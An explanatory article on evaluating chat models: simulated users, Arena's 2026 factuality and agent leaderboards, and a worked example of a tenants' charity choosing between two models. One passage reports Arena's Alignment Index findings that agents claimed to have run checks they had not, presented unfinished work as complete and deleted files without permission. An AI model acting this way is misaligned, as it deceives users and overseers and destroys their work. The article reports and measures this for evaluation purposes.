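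Chang and colleagues probably widened the remaining gap by stopping participants from copying and pasting the question. They wanted to imitate someone with a question in mind. That is realistic for a person wondering about a mortgage, but a student with a worksheet would paste the problem in and get results closer to the model's own. The participants also had no personal interest in the answers beyond the 10 cents.

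ChatBench can't show whether votes would have predicted the joint results any better, because its participants never chose between the two models. It also covers only questions with one right answer, so it doesn't measure how much either model would help someone write a letter.

### Can simulated users replace people?

Chang and colleagues trained GPT-4o to imitate their participants, using conversations about 60% of the questions, and tested it on the rest. Before this training, the simulated users made too few mistakes, so their results overestimated people's accuracy. Training raised the correlation between simulated and real users' accuracy from 0.41 to 0.63 for conversations with GPT-4o, and from 0.39 to 0.65 for those with Llama.

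However, testing Llama alone with free replies gave a correlation of 0.61 on the same questions, compared with 0.49 for GPT-4o. The trained simulator clearly improved the correlation for GPT-4o, but the gain for Llama hardly justified the extra work.

Simulated users are more useful for testing whether a model works well for different kinds of people. In *PersonaChatBench* (2026), DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 93 on 100 health tasks with a simulated learner who wanted examples first, and 76 on the same tasks with a simulated professional. A developer who saw only the average would miss that difference. Only tests with real professionals can show whether they would have the same trouble.

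### What Arena added to its votes in 2026

Arena became known for its votes, but in 2026 it began to publish other measures. The most relevant to chat models is *factuality*, which Arena introduced on 14 July as an optional setting on its text and search leaderboards.

Software first extracts the claims in each answer that someone could check on the web. "The current US president is 82" qualifies, but "the president is doing a good job" doesn't. Search agents then estimate the probability that each claim is true. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the average probabilities for the two answers, the factuality result for A is

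$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(p_A - p_B)/T}},$$

where $T$ is a constant that makes these results vary about as much as the votes do. Equal averages give 0.5, a tie. An answer with no checkable claims ties with one whose claims are true and beats one whose claims are false. Arena then looks for the ratings that best fit both the votes and the factuality results, giving factuality a weight of 25%.

In the first set of text data, which covered about 130,000 comparisons, 87% of claims were true, and answers averaged five claims. If errors were randomly distributed, about half of five-claim answers would contain at least one false claim. The real share is probably lower because errors tend to cluster in the same answers. Claims about law and government were the least accurate.

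Most of the voters' favourite models lost points as the weight on factuality rose. OpenAI's and xAI's models generally gained or stayed level, while Anthropic's and Google's fell or stayed level. The order at the top therefore depends partly on the 25% weight given to factuality, which is a judgment about what matters. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) explains that a weight of 100% would favour answers that say almost nothing.

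Like votes, the method doesn't account for how serious an error is, so someone choosing a model for medical questions would still need to look at which claims are false.

Arena's other new measures cover agents at work on tasks such as writing software or preparing documents. On 4 June, Arena launched a leaderboard based on what happens during these tasks. It assigns models to sessions at random and compares the outcomes, so no side-by-side vote is needed. The original five measures were:

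- whether the user finally marked the task as a success,
- whether praise outnumbered complaints,
- whether the agent fixed a mistake once the user had pointed it out,
- how quickly it recovered from a failed command,
- whether it tried to use a tool that didn't exist, which Arena calls *tool hallucination*.

Arena revised the list in November. Its *Coding Index* (2026), dated 22 November, shows task completion, praise and complaints, response to corrections, and reliability with commands. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the index by 107 points, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 is slightly ahead on task completion.

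These measures are closer to what people accomplish than a vote on one answer, but the original success measure still relied on users' approval, and a user who doesn't notice a hidden fault will approve the work. Arena noticed agents presenting unfinished work as complete, and on 8 October it launched an Alignment Index to measure this directly. The index covers unauthorized actions, false attribution and deceptive completion, according to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026). Arena (2026) compared 27 models across 90,000 sessions and found that even leading ones sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they hadn't.

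### Choosing between two fine-tuned models

Suppose a charity wants a chat assistant to help tenants understand their rights and write to their landlords. It has two fine-tuned versions of the same base model. Model B scores 88.5% on MMLU and model A scores 88.0%, but tenants prefer A's answers in 62% of the 400 comparisons in which they pick a winner. All the figures in this example are invented. The charity should start with the easiest checks, because they may settle the matter.

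**The charity should check whether the two gaps are real.** B's half-point lead on MMLU is about the size of the margin of error, so it may be luck. The charity should still look at the questions on which the models disagree. If A lost points by leaving out the answer letter, the gap doesn't measure knowledge. If B's extra correct answers are mostly about law, there is more reason to worry about A's advice. A won 62% of 400 votes, which is well beyond chance, so tenants do prefer A unless a few people cast most of the votes.

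The charity can test why tenants prefer A. Perhaps A's answers are longer and end with a list of next steps. The charity can instruct B to do the same and repeat the vote. If B's share rises from 38% to 49%, most of A's advantage came from length and format, which one line of instructions can supply. Style control can give a first estimate of this effect from the existing votes, but it can't show how B would perform with new instructions. An LLM judge could speed up testing different instructions, but it should be a model other than A or B, because Arena reported in September that LLM judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do.

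Housing advisers should check both models' answers to real tenants' questions, without knowing which model wrote which, and mark any error that could cause a tenant to lose money or their home. Some questions should come from tenants who are upset or already believe something false. If model A made serious errors in 6% of answers and model B in 3%, the margin of error on that difference could be as large as 3.4 percentage points with 300 questions, so the result would be inconclusive. With 1,000 questions, it would be at most 1.9 points, and the charity could be confident that B is safer.

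A tenants' charity comparing chat models A and B could measure how well people complete a task with each. It would randomly assign tenants to A, B or no assistant, and ask them to work out the deadline for reclaiming a deposit and write the letter. Advisers would grade the results. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 60% to 70%, the charity would need about 350 people in each group. The group without an assistant is worth the expense because both models might help people no more than a good leaflet would.

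The choice then depends on how these results combine:

| Result | Choice |
|---|---|
| Errors and task results are about the same | A, because tenants prefer it |
| Errors are about the same, and A's users complete more tasks correctly | A |
| New instructions close the gap in votes, task results are about the same, and B makes fewer serious errors | B with the new instructions |
| A makes more serious errors, and its users complete fewer tasks correctly | B, even if it still gets only 38% of the votes |

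The half-point difference on MMLU doesn't decide any of these cases. It could have done so only if the charity had no better information about errors.

The choice is difficult when A helps more people but also harms more. Suppose that out of 100 tenants using A, 75 send a correct letter and 5 make a serious mistake, while the rest give up and call the charity. With B, 68 succeed and 2 make a serious mistake. Choosing A leads to seven more successes and three more serious mistakes, so it is worthwhile only if a serious mistake does less harm than about 2.3 successes do good. For tenants who could lose their homes by missing a deadline, the charity should choose B. If the same figures came from a recipe assistant, where a serious mistake means a ruined dinner, A would be the better model.
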